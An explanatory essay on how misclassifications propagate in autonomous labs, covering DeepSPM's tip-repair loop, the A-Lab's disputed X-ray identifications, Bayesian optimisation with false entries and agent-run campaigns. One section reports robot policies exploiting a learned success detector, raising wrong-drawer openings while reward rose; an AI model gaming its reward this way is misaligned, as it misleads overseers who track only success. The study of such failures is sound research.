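DeepSPM, a system built by Krull and colleagues, autonomously controlled a microscope with a platinum-iridium tip for 86 hours, imaging magnesium phthalocyanine, a flat molecule, on silver. It took more than 16,000 images, about one every 19 seconds, and repaired the tip 117 times.

For each measurement, the system moved to the nearest unused patch of surface and took a partial image, which it discarded because the scanner was still settling. It then took a second image for evaluation. Simple rules based on measured heights and scanner position checked whether the tip had lost contact, crashed or landed on a rough patch. They detected two lost contacts and 1,075 rough regions during the run. Images that passed these checks went to the classifier, which used a threshold of 0.9.

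The system started a repair only after ten "bad" images in a row. A second neural network then chose one of 12 pulses and dips, and the controller applied it in the middle of the largest clean patch of silver in view. The system took another image after each action and ended the repair at the first one classified as "good". The ten-image rule was meant partly to allow for variation in the sample, but it also means that if one image is wrongly classified as "good" during a repair, the repair ends and another can start only after ten more "bad" images in a row.

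After the run, the team inspected the images by hand. About 87% of those that DeepSPM had labelled "good" were free of defects and artefacts, and about 86% of the repairs had been necessary. The classifier had earlier classified 94% of the test images correctly. Krull and colleagues say the run's figures are unrelated to this score, because the tip, the sample and the images in the run all depended on DeepSPM's own decisions. The test set had a good tip in 25% of its images, whereas the share in the run depended on how well the system repaired its tip and how soon it noticed damage.

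The figures should also be kept apart because DeepSPM labelled every image taken outside a repair as "good", whatever the classifier's verdict on it, unless there was a rough surface, lost contact or a crash. The label therefore included the ten rejected images that triggered each repair. About 100 of the 117 repairs were necessary, so the rule probably labelled at least 1,000 flawed images as good. The whole run contained at most roughly 2,000 flawed images with that label, so the rule may account for half of them or more. If DeepSPM had stored only the images that the classifier accepted, and the classifier had performed as it did in the test, the clean share would have risen from 87% to about 99%, but about one clean image in eight would have been lost.

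### What the test scores imply for the run

Krull and colleagues' published scores are enough to estimate how long a wrongly accepted tip would stay in use. They did not make this calculation themselves. On the test set, 87% of the images classified as good were good, 96% of those classified as bad were bad, and 25% of all images were good. If the classifier accepted a share $A$ of the images, then

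$$0.87A+0.04(1-A)=0.25,$$

which gives $A\approx 25\%$. It follows that the classifier accepted about 88% of the good images and 4.4% of the bad ones. These rates also reproduce the reported accuracy of 94%.

Repairs during the run took 4.93 steps on average, so the classifier accepted about one tip in five. Given its test error rates, we can estimate that each conditioning step worked about 19% of the time and that about 18% of the repairs, or 20 of the 117, ended on a bad tip. This estimate assumes that attempts are independent, and nobody has checked it against the images.

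After such an ending, DeepSPM went back to measuring and needed ten rejections in a row before it would try again. If the classifier rejects each image from a bad tip with probability $q$, independently of the others, the average number of images before ten rejections in a row is

$$\frac{1-q^{10}}{(1-q)\,q^{10}}.$$

With $q = 95.6\%$ this is about 13 images, or four minutes at DeepSPM's pace, and the storage rule labels all of them as good. That loss is small, but the result is very different if the classifier repeatedly mistakes certain bad tips for good ones.

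| Chance that the classifier accepts an image from this bad tip | Average images before a repair starts | Time at DeepSPM's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 13 | 4 minutes |
| 20% | 42 | 13 minutes |
| 50% | 2,046 | 11 hours |

The average error rate from a test does not show which of these cases applies. The 4.4% could mean that the classifier accepts every kind of bad tip once in 23 images, or that it accepts 9% of bad tips in half of their images and always rejects the rest. In the second case, every bad tip that the loop accepts belongs to that 9%. The manual inspection limits how bad this can have been for DeepSPM. One tip of the kind in the last row would have produced about as many flawed images as the inspectors found in the whole run, unless they also missed its flaws.

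The unnecessary repairs show more directly that the errors came in clusters. In the test, the classifier rejected about 12% of good images. If the errors were independent, ten false rejects in a row would occur less than once in a billion tries. Yet 16 of the repairs, about 14%, were unnecessary. Independent errors would produce that many in a run of this length only if the classifier rejected about 55% of the images from good tips.

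Clusters can arise because consecutive images usually come from the same tip and from neighbouring patches of the same sample. A slightly dull tip might score 0.85 each time, just below the threshold, and be rejected ten times although a microscopist would have kept using it. An unusual arrangement of molecules could have the same effect for as long as the microscope stays near it. Some of the 16 may also be disagreements between the classifier and the people who judged the repairs. Ten images of the same tip in the same area provide much less evidence than ten independent images would.

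In automated tuning of quantum dots, one gap in a neural network's training data led about a third of completed runs to the wrong result. The program described in *Auto-tuning of double dot devices in situ with machine learning* (2019) adjusted the voltages on a silicon-germanium device until the network classified the scan as a double dot. In 13 of 38 completed runs, early scans showed kinds of single dot that were scarce in the training data, and the network mislabelled them. All 13 runs ended in a region that the network classified as a double dot but that was really a single dot. The network's overall accuracy was 81.9%, and independent errors at that rate would have scattered wrong endings across the runs instead of clustering them in this way.

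### When the classifier also sets the reward

In some loops, the classifier's output both determines the next action and trains the system that chooses actions. The network that chose DeepSPM's repairs learned by reinforcement, trying actions and gradually favouring those that earned more reward. It lost one point for each repair it tried and gained ten when the classifier returned "good". A bad tip that the classifier accepted therefore earned the same reward as a good one.

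This problem arises in robots that learn from a trained success detector. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) explains that a policy, the learned rule for choosing actions, can drift into situations unlike those in the detector's training data, where the detector wrongly reports success. Avoiding this would require examples of failure from every situation the robot could reach. Nobody can supply those in advance, so the paper's method asks the user to label a modest number of situations as learning proceeds. *SERL* (2024), which presents software for training robots, describes an automatic remedy. After each round of learning, the program adds every situation the policy has reached to the detector's training set as a failure and retrains the detector, so the policy and the detector improve in response to each other.

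The damage can be hard to see because real successes may increase at the same time. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a network that judges from camera images whether a robot has done what it was told. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of trials and failed by opening a wrong one in 14.1%. Training raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong openings by 10.9. When the team instead based rewards on the simulator's record of which drawer had opened, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong openings by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

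The trained policies then controlled a real arm, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong openings rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, and to 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. Success improved in both cases, so a laboratory that tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong openings.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that training makes an outcome more common when it scores above the outcomes it can replace. Most of the robot's early failures achieved very little and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored nearly as high as success, so training replaced the low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Robometer, which gave the scores, seemed accurate because most failures were easy to distinguish from successes. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85%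 of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing.

A tip classifier could have the same weakness. Badly blurred or streaked images are easy to reject and may make up most of a test set, while a slightly double tip may score almost as high as a sharp one. Training would then favour any action that turns an obviously bad tip into a slightly double one. It is unclear whether this happened in DeepSPM. In tests where the team deliberately damaged the tip after each repair, the trained network needed 7.5 steps on average, compared with 10.5 for a program that chose actions at random. This suggests that the network produced good tips more often. If so, given the test error rates, the network's chance of success per step would be about 11%, compared with 6% for random choice.

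But the network's repairs would have been just as short if it had produced no more good tips than random choice, and the classifier had mistaken its bad tips for good ones 8.5% of the time instead of 4.4%. About 60% of its repairs would then have ended on a bad tip, compared with about 29% if the network did produce more good tips. Krull and colleagues compared the two methods by the number of steps, which cannot distinguish between these explanations. People could distinguish between them by judging the final tips without knowing which method had produced them.

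The natural reading is still more likely, because DeepSPM had only 12 rather crude actions with unpredictable results, which left little room to steer the tip towards a particular deceptive shape. A robot arm has much finer control over its drawer. The protection that crude control provides will weaken as automated microscopes gain finer control over their tips. The 87% of clean images also supports the natural reading, because it came from a run in which this network made all the repairs.

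The reward can also limit how much a policy gains from misclassified results. In *Precise large-scale chemical transformations on surfaces*, image classifiers sorted each molecule after a voltage treatment as successfully broken at the chosen bond, still intact, or indeterminate. A success added one point to the reward, an intact molecule subtracted 0.2, and an indeterminate one subtracted ten, with a small further deduction for every attempt. The policy could still be rewarded for damage that resembled a success, but it was penalized for damage that looked unfamiliar. The success rate rose from 43% in the first 60 rounds to 62% afterwards, and one promising setting, repeated on 49 molecules, reached 80%.

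### Errors over many steps

If an experiment consists of $n$ steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $r$, the whole experiment succeeds with probability $r^n$. When each step is 99% reliable, a 20-step experiment succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step experiment succeeds 37% of the time. The formula underestimates the success of an image survey, where one bad image does not affect the next. It fits best where each step builds on the one before and nothing later reveals a mistake.

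The program described in *Tuning arrays with rays* (2022) puts a chosen number of electrons into a pair of quantum dots by loading them one at a time and looking for the change in signal that marks each arrival. If it misses a change, or mistakes noise for one, its count is wrong from then on. In simulations of seven devices, with 100 runs on each, the program reached the chosen numbers in only 0.1% of runs when it had no correction for noise. When it recalibrated each time a quality check found the data too poor, success rose to about 70%. An earlier stage of the tuning worked well with or without the correction, so success at that stage was a poor guide to whether the final count would be right.

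A calibration error can spread in the same way without stopping the experiment. In one of Isogawa and colleagues' runs, a language-model agent had to find the resonant frequency of a defect in diamond before measuring how long the defect's spin stayed coherent. The agent had stored instructions not to treat a successful curve fit as sufficient evidence that a resonance existed. It applied them more broadly than the team had intended and set the frequency from the lowest measured point on the curve, which could leave the setting slightly off. The later measurements depended on the difference between the true resonance and the chosen frequency, so the error carried over into them. The agent eventually moved its setting by 0.6 megahertz, a large correction compared with the deliberate offsets of 1.0 to 1.5 megahertz it was using. Even then, it did not connect the odd frequencies in its data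 with the earlier error until a person gave it advice.

Isogawa and colleagues turned this episode into a test. They gave three models the project's records as they stood after each of the five measurements and checked whether the models flagged the calibration as a possible problem. The best combination of model and reasoning setting flagged it in 55 of 100 runs. With the records as they stood after the fourth measurement, no model flagged it in any run. Many responses correctly noted that the signal moved when the agent changed its deliberate offset, but did not address the cause of the remaining discrepancy. The models seem to have stopped looking for other causes once they had a plausible explanation for part of the data.

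An experiment can limit the spread of errors by revisiting earlier decisions when later steps fail. *Fully autonomous tuning of a spin qubit* (2024) describes a program that turns a quantum-dot device into a working qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, in four stages. Each stage produces a ranked list of candidate settings and passes one to the next stage. If the next stage fails, the program returns to the list and tries another candidate. The last stage drives the qubit with microwaves and checks for the oscillations that a working qubit should show. A false accept in the first stage therefore causes only a delay, provided that a later stage exposes it, because the program goes back only when a later stage fails.

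A microscope can apply only part of this method. It can return to an earlier position or setting, but not to an earlier tip, because nobody recorded the arrangement of the last few atoms and no known action would restore it. For example, two identical pulses had opposite effects in the work of Cheng and colleagues. If the controller pulses a good tip by mistake, it can only continue conditioning until another good tip appears.

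### Damage to the tip and the surface

If the 16 unnecessary repairs in DeepSPM's run were as long as the average repair, they would have involved about 80 pulses and dips. If 18% of repairs ended on a bad tip, as estimated earlier, about three of the 16 would have replaced a good tip with a bad one that the loop then used for measurements, so a series of false rejects would have led directly to a false accept.

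A needless repair also uses up clean surface and can delay the experiment, even if it doesn't ruin the tip. DeepSPM avoided the area around each spot where it had conditioned the tip, and the size of that area depended on the conditioning action. It avoided a similar circle around every rough patch. The smallest circle around a rough patch had a radius of 25 nanometres, which covers as much surface as about 20 of the system's images, and the radius grew when the system encountered several rough patches in a row. When no usable region remained within reach, the controller had to withdraw the tip, move it a much larger distance and approach the surface again. It then waited two minutes for the scanner to settle.

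Some systems respond to repeated failure with stronger actions. The bond-breaking system assesses its tip indirectly, by whether it can find suitable molecules in an image. It usually dips the tip 2 to 5.5 nanometres into the gold, but after several failed searches (four by default) it goes down to 10 nanometres. The deeper dip makes sense if the tip is very poor, but the same rule also applies it to a working tip when that part of the surface has few suitable molecules.

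A wrong classification can do more damage when the tip is building something. In *Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning*, Chen, Aapro and colleagues (2022) used an STM tip to move single silver atoms across a silver surface. They warn that unsuitable settings can crash the tip into the surface or displace neighbouring atoms. The right settings depend on the tip's condition. One fixed set brought the atom to its target in 100% of trials with one tip condition, but in only 92% and 68% with two others. A controller that failed to detect a change in the tip would keep using unsuitable settings. Their learning program recovered to a success rate of more than 95% after further training with each new tip. A missed target was usually recoverable, since the atom remained on the surface and the controller could try to move it again.

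Chen and colleagues also used a classifier to save time. A full scan after every move was slow, so a neural network and a simple formula estimated from the electrical current whether the atom had moved. If they indicated that it hadn't, the system often skipped the scan and assumed that the atom was still in its old place. If the atom had in fact moved, the system would send the tip back to an empty spot for the next move, with an outdated map of the atoms around it. The next scan would correct the map but could not undo a collision.

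A similar error in the bond-breaking system is harder to recover from. If the classifier mistakes a finished molecule for an intact one, the program applies voltage again. This can break other bonds, turn the molecule over or move it far from its original position. In the team's first tests, which used randomly chosen settings on 150 molecules, 34% ended as clear successes and most of the rest were indeterminate. The program abandons indeterminate molecules, so a misjudged attempt can use up the sample as well as spoil a measurement.

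Whether a builder can correct a misplaced atom depends on the material. Alonso Perez and colleagues describe how two groups learned to return a hydrogen atom from the tip to a dangling bond on silicon, which erases a mistake in a pattern like Rashidi and Wolkow's wire. Alonso Perez and colleagues had tried the same transfer and failed. On copper, they could place single atoms by pressing a loaded tip gently into the surface, but after one atom the tip often released a cluster of two, three or more. Other groups have placed single atoms reliably hundreds of times. Even so, the contact can reshape the tip, so an attempt to place or remove an atom can change the tip that the controller uses for the next one.

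## How do wrong classifications reach the data and the published result?

A wrong classification can let a faulty measurement into the data or mislabel a sound one. Either error can reach publication, because a stored spectrum or diffraction pattern may look normal even when its label is wrong. If software chooses the next experiment based on stored results, one error can also change which data the laboratory collects.

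### A tip can be good for images and bad for spectra

Microscopists also use the STM for spectroscopy. The controller holds the tip still above one spot, sweeps the voltage and records how steeply the current changes. A peak in this slope marks an energy at which the molecule or surface under the tip has electron states. But the current also depends on the tip's own electron states, so spectroscopy needs a sharp tip whose states vary little with energy. Otherwise the tip's states can look like features of the sample or hide real ones.

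A 2025 automated experiment that used Barker and colleagues' template method shows how often a sharp tip falls short of this. The researchers studied tin phthalocyanine on gold at about 5 kelvin. The molecule is flat except for its tin atom, which sticks out either away from the surface ("tin-up") or towards it ("tin-down").

Each tip had to pass three checks. The program first varied the distance between tip and surface and tested whether the current changed exponentially, as it should in tunnelling. This let it reject unstable tips without taking an image. It then took an image and compared it with a template of a tin-up molecule, accepting the tip only if the match score exceeded 0.98. Finally, it repeated the distance test in case the tip had changed during the scan. If a tip failed, the program conditioned it and started again, and after several failures in a row it moved to a distant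 part of the surface. If the tip passed, the program recorded spectra at 15 places on bare gold and then over the centre of each molecule in view.

The spectra of bare gold showed whether the tip was fit for spectroscopy. Clean gold has a well-known electron state that appears as a step near −0.48 volts, and a tip that cannot reproduce the step is unreliable for measuring an unfamiliar molecule. Of the 86 tips that passed the image and current checks, only 30 showed the step well enough to count as good.

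The researchers had measured molecules with all 86 tips, so they could compare spectra from the 30 good tips with spectra from the 56 bad ones. The good tips supplied 49 spectra of tin-down molecules, whose average has a clear peak near 0.8 volts. Earlier work on silver had found the same molecular state at about 0.75 volts. The bad tips supplied 71 spectra, whose average has a much weaker peak. If the researchers had relied only on the image and current checks, 59% of the spectra would have come from unsuitable tips. The pooled average would have understated the peak, and a reader could have mistaken this for a property of the molecule on gold.

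This comparison is convincing because the researchers sorted the tips by their spectra of gold, not by their spectra of the molecule. If they had kept only the molecular spectra that showed the expected peak, the average would have contained the peak whether or not it was typical. Some spectra from good tips also lacked a clear peak, which is a reason to average over many tips. But averaging reduces only the flaws that differ from tip to tip. If most of the tips weaken the same peak, adding more spectra makes the average more precise but still leaves the peak too weak.

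Even tips that passed the stricter test were not good for every purpose. A second molecular state, expected near −0.85 volts, was not visible with the good tips, possibly because a broad shoulder in the spectrum hid it. The researchers had defined "good" by the step in the gold spectrum and accepted spectra that sloped at lower voltages. They call this definition somewhat arbitrary and say it depends on what the user wants to study. Someone studying the state at −0.85 volts would need a different test, which might reject many of the 30.

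The researchers built two classifiers for the gold spectra. One was a small convolutional network, the best of 72 they trained. The other subtracted any steady slope from the spectrum and calculated how far the remainder differed from a perfect step. The table gives their scores on 521 spectra that a person had labelled. The error counts are estimates from those scores, which imply that about 170 of the spectra were good.

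| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 86% | 85% | 70% | about 21 | about 51 |
| Comparison with a step | 82% | 86% | 53% | about 15 | about 80 |

The researchers expect a conditioning loop to finish on a bad tip about equally often with either method, because their precisions are close, though the step method would take longer. If one attempt in ten produced a tip fit for spectroscopy, about 43% of runs would end on an unfit tip with either method, according to the earlier formula for repeated conditioning.

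The count of 30 good tips also comes from automatic classification. Since both methods rejected many spectra that a person had labeled good, some of the 56 rejected tips were probably usable. If so, the bad tips among them weakened the molecular peak more than the published averages indicate.

### When the measurement changes what the label describes

The same experiment lost part of its data although the classifier had made no mistake. The program located the molecules in an image, labelled each one tin-up or tin-down, and saved each spectrum under that label. In a test on 13 images, it identified the tin-up molecules without error and the tin-down ones with 95% accuracy. But the voltage sweep that followed the labelling could flip a tin-up molecule into the tin-down position.

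Researchers already knew of this flip on silver, where it is irreversible and usually requires a deliberate pulse beyond −1.9 volts. On gold it commonly happened at −1.5 volts, within the range of the sweep. Shorter measurements made it less likely but did not prevent it. The molecule could flip when the controller first set the voltage or partway through the sweep, so a spectrum labelled "tin-up" might describe either position or both, and its shape did not reliably show which. The researchers therefore reported only the tin-down spectra.

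The label described the molecule's state before the measurement, and that state could change while the spectrum was being recorded, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped. If the flip is as irreversible on gold as on silver, a second image after each spectrum might have helped, because any molecule that was still tin-up afterwards must have been tin-up throughout. A tip check has the same limitation as the label, since a tip can pass the check and then change during the next scan.

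### The A-Lab's X-ray identifications

The best-known dispute over an autonomous laboratory concerns how its products were classified, not its instruments. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to mix powders, heat them and measure the results by X-ray diffraction. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. They later corrected the paper and changed "novel" in its title to "inorganic".

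A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. In the A-Lab, a neural network compared each measured pattern with those of candidate crystals. It had learned to recognise the lab's targets from simulated patterns, because the lab had no measured ones for them. The network ran 100 times with a random half of some of its connections switched off, and its confidence score was the share of runs that gave the same answer. A second program then estimated how much of each substance the powder contained, using Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals in the powder until the calculated pattern matches the measured one.

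These results decided what the A-Lab did next. If they showed that the target made up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab stopped working on it. A false accept therefore ended the search, and no later step used the product in a way that could expose the error. If they showed a lower yield, a planning program worked out which pairs of substances had reacted and added the reactions to a database that it consulted for every target. The database eventually held 88 reactions.

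The planning program used this database to skip experiments. If a recipe gave the same products at low temperature as an earlier recipe, the program skipped the higher-temperature experiments on the assumption that those results would match too. In an example from the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues, the target was a phosphate of calcium, titanium and nickel, with 72 possible experiments. The program dropped 24 of them at once, because earlier results had shown that one ingredient, calcium hydroxide, turns into calcium oxide before the reaction begins. It then found that all the remaining recipes led to one of two unreactive mixtures, and stopped trying to make the target.

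A misidentified substance could therefore rule out a recipe that would have worked, for the same target or another, and the outcome would look like a failure of the chemistry. Szymanski and colleagues accept that the software may not identify mixtures conclusively, but say it generally recognises the main component, which guides the search. However, the planning program also relied on minor components. For one target, it distinguished two reaction routes by whether a by-product was present in large or small amounts, and then classed the synthesis as a failure.

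Szymanski and colleagues trained the refinement program on only eight patterns, all from samples of a single lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. The A-Lab's targets, by contrast, contained 33 elements in total. Training rewarded the program for bringing the calculated pattern closer to the measured one, but a close match does not prove that the model contains the right crystals.

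In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one error in 35 of the 36 products classed as full successes. In 18 cases the calculated pattern fitted the data too poorly to support any identification, and three of the compounds were already in the standard database of crystal structures.

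The most common error, in 24 of the 36, was overlooking disorder. In many crystals, two elements share the same set of sites at random. The database from which the A-Lab drew its targets contains only ordered structures, where each element has its own sites, because the underlying calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom. An ordered structure can therefore look like a new material when chemists already know the disordered version. One of the A-Lab's products was supposedly a new ordered oxide of tin, antimony and lead. Its predicted pattern is almost identical to that of a known disordered compound, and a mixture of that compound and tin oxide explained the data well. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who reports a new material must first try to explain the evidence with known ones.

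They marked no error in only one full success, a phosphate of calcium and iron, which is also the A-Lab's main example of learning from failure. Early recipes for it produced two intermediates that had little tendency to react further. The planning program searched for ingredients that might not form them, and reached the target with a 75% yield. So the loop could work as intended when the identifications were sound.

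Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied to early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he offered more data to support the syntheses and agreed that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the demonstration but a weaker one of the list of compounds, since readers would use the list without caring who had identified them. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist who took no part in either study, told the magazine that the approach deserved high-level publication, but she also agreed that the software had mistaken variants of one material for separate new compounds.

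In their *Author Correction* of January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues reported re-analysing the patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | none | 4 |
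| Recipes tested | 355 | 353 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% | 30% |

The correction explains that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. But the original paper stated that, to the team's knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no earlier synthesis reports, so readers had good reason to think "novel" meant new to science. The corrected version acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets.

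The findings "36 confirmed" and "none new" are largely compatible. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces the target in either ordered or partly disordered form, so a known disordered compound can be a success without being a discovery. By this standard, the software was right about at least 90% of the successes it reported. That accuracy is respectable for deciding when to stop work on a target, but, as with the tips, the same classifications were inadequate for another use, in this case supporting a claim of novelty.

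Some disagreement remains about the poor fits. Szymanski and colleagues say they could fit the pattern satisfactorily for all 36 compounds only by including the target. They also say many samples contain prominent by-products, so the presence of the target does not prove that it exceeded the 50% threshold at which the A-Lab was meant to stop. Because the correction counts errors only among the reported successes, it cannot show how many workable recipes the A-Lab skipped.

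### How a wrong label misleads an optimiser

Many automated laboratories choose their experiments by Bayesian optimisation, which *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) reviews. The software fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For every untried set of conditions, the model gives a predicted result and an uncertainty. A formula then selects the next experiment, favouring conditions where the predicted result is good or the uncertainty is large.

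The standard model treats each stored result as the true value plus a small random error, so it has no category for a result that is simply wrong. The effect is easiest to see with a single measurement $y_1$, taken at conditions $x_1$. The prediction at other conditions $x$ is

$$\mu(x)=m+\frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\,(y_1-m),$$

where $m$ is the prediction before any data, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ is the variance of the random error, and $k$ expresses how closely the model expects results at two sets of conditions to agree. If $y_1$ is wrong by some amount, the prediction at $x$ is wrong by a fraction of that amount. The fraction shrinks with distance, which the model measures in length scales, a setting for how far apart conditions can be and still give similar results. With a common choice of $k$ and little noise, the fraction is about 61% at one length scale, 14%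 at two and 1% at three.

The model's uncertainty at $x$ is given by

$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

This formula does not contain $y_1$, so the model's uncertainty is the same around a false result as around a true one, unless the software changes the model's settings in response to the odd result.

A falsely poor result can do more lasting damage than a falsely good one, because the software then avoids that region and may never collect the data that would correct the mistake. After a falsely good result, the software runs more experiments in the same region, and these tend to reveal the mistake. The false result can still do harm in the meantime. A common selection formula scores each candidate by its expected improvement on the best result so far, so a false record makes real improvements look worthless.

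*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. ÓPTIMA is a language-model agent that sets up and supervises Bayesian optimisation. In one campaign, it had to find a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. The program it used recorded every failed evaluation as 180°, the worst possible value. One failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the robotic platform could not prepare. The optimiser's next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol.

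Two later failures were more misleading because the platform could prepare the mixtures, which contained 30% to 36% ethanol and were close to the best ones found by then. A light had shifted slightly, so the image software could not trace the edge of the droplet, and the program again entered 180°. If the true angle was about 70°, each entry was 110° too high. With no other measurements nearby, an error of that size would raise the prediction by about 15° even two length scales away, whereas the whole campaign improved the angle by less than 4°.

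ÓPTIMA reviewed the results and identified the 180° entries as the problem. With the operator's approval, it began a new campaign from the 18 valid measurements. The new program retried a failed reading up to twice and sent no value to the optimiser if the retries also failed. There were no further failures. The best angle, 67.8°, came from a final experiment at the highest ethanol content the platform could prepare, in a part of the range that the false entries had made the optimiser less likely to sample.

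A false zero is harder to notice than a false 180°. In another of Möller and colleagues' campaigns, ÓPTIMA optimised the yield of a light-driven reaction. The first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, and the platform marked the analysis as passed. Either the reaction had made no product, or the software had failed to find the product's peak in the spectrum. ÓPTIMA's program sent a result to the optimiser if the analysis had passed and the yield was a finite number, and the zero met both conditions whichever explanation was true.

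The operator asked ÓPTIMA to investigate. It retrieved the raw signal from the spectrometer, confirmed that the instrument had completed the intended 32 scans, and estimated the noise. The spectrum had a strong peak from another fluorine compound, so the instrument could detect fluorine. There was no real peak where the product's should have been, so the zero was genuine. If it had been false, the optimiser would have learned to avoid conditions that might have worked.

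ÓPTIMA was also set to halt the campaign after five consecutive results with no yield or no peak, on the assumption that such a streak would indicate a faulty instrument. That rule cannot detect a single false zero, and it suits only campaigns in which real zeros are rare. An earlier human-directed campaign on the same platform had 27 zero yields in 50 experiments. If those zeros came in random order, a streak of five was more likely than not, and the rule would probably have stopped the campaign unnecessarily.

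Simulations suggest that optimisers tolerate a consistent error well. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) simulated a laboratory for microfluidics, the handling of tiny amounts of liquid, with every result 20% too high or too low. Loops that kept updating their model needed about three to five measurements to succeed, while a model that started out perfectly accurate but never updated needed about six or seven. This was a mild test because the simulation expressed the target on the same distorted scale, and multiplying every result by the same factor does not change which conditions are best.

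Occasional large errors are a different problem, and a model designed to tolerate outliers may not be enough to handle them. *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers* (2017) found that such a model gave suboptimal results when used by itself, and proposed a method that did better on benchmarks. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (2025) deals with errors of unlimited size.

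A language model that picks experiments directly may be unaffected by wrong labels because it learns little from the results. Möller and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gupta and colleagues randomly shuffled the measured outcomes before showing them to an agent. The agent's performance hardly changed, which indicates that it relied mainly on prior knowledge to choose experiments.

### Records that allow a later correction

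People will find most errors in a fast laboratory after the experiment, if at all. The A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, so people cannot examine each result before the next experiment begins. How much they can correct later depends on what the laboratory stored.

The raw measurement matters most for checking a classification. Szymanski and colleagues could re-analyse the A-Lab's products because they still had the diffraction patterns. Leeman and colleagues had to work from plots in the published supplement. Their software could not pick out the data points, so they reconstructed each pattern by adding the calculated curve to the plotted difference between curve and data. They also lacked the instrument settings, and they acknowledge that the reconstructed patterns were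 of lower quality than the originals. Publishing the patterns as numerical data, together with the settings, would have made the dispute easier to resolve.

Re-analysing raw data can settle a classification only if the data contain enough information to identify the substance. It cannot resolve the four inconclusive A-Lab compounds, because their diffraction patterns are too similar to those of other known substances. Recatala Gomez (2026) describes an A-Lab that now combines diffraction with a second X-ray technique, which identifies the elements in a sample. Older products would need new measurements of the powder, and the A-Lab makes several grams of each product, enough to keep some for this purpose.

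A laboratory should also store the classifier's classification and score next to the raw data, with the threshold and software version. Researchers can then apply a stricter threshold years later and check whether their conclusion still holds. A single final label does not allow this, particularly if it records something other than the classification, as in DeepSPM, which stored rejected images as "good". The 180° entries had a similar fault, since one number stood for both an impossible recipe and a failed reading. ÓPTIMA could undo the damage only because the failures could still be distinguished from the valid measurements.

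Each microscope record also needs to identify the tip state it belongs to, when the controller last conditioned the tip, and which checks the tip passed before and after the measurement. In the tin phthalocyanine study, researchers could separate good spectra from bad because they had linked every molecular spectrum to gold spectra from the same tip. They could not make the tin-up spectra usable because they had no reliable record of which molecules had flipped.

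The check history also limits how much data one failed check puts in doubt. Suppose a microscope records 1,000 spectra and checks the tip after every 50. If the tip passes one check and fails the next, it probably changed between them, so only those 50 spectra are suspect. Without the times of the checks, every spectrum recorded before the failure would be suspect. If the check sometimes accepts a bad tip, it is safer to discard the previous 50 as well.

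Much of the data an optimiser collects after a false entry remains usable, because a measurement made for a mistaken reason is still valid. This is why ÓPTIMA could reuse 18 such measurements. However, deleting the false entry does not supply the results of experiments that the optimiser avoided because of it. ÓPTIMA's optimisation software records the prediction, uncertainty and selection score behind each suggestion, so a researcher can find out which choices depended on the false entry. A laboratory that skips recipes, like the A-Lab, would need to record which earlier observation ruled out each one. If that observation later proved wrong, researchers could use the record to identify which skipped experiments to run.

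## What happens when the instrument is in a state the classifier was never taught?

A classifier with a fixed list of categories assigns a new fault to one of them, sometimes with high confidence, and the instrument then applies a remedy meant for something else. Language-model agents have no fixed list. In the few recorded cases, they usually detected that something was wrong but attributed it to familiar causes, and a person had to find the real one.

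### Why a new fault gets an old label

The last step of most neural classifiers turns raw scores into probabilities. If the network gives category $k$ the score $z_k$, the probability it reports is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

These probabilities always add up to one, so none is left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between the scores. A tip classifier that scores "good" at 6 and "bad" at 2 gives "good" a probability of 98%. Scores of −6 and −10 give the same 98%, even if such low scores mean that the image resembles neither category.

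Confidence also doesn't have to fall as the input moves away from the training data. In the simplest classifiers, each score is a weighted sum of features of the image, so a fault that doubles every feature roughly doubles the gap between the scores. A gap of 2 gives 88% confidence, a gap of 4 gives 98% and a gap of 8 gives 99.97%. Training doesn't correct this, because it adjusts the classifier using only images from the known categories.

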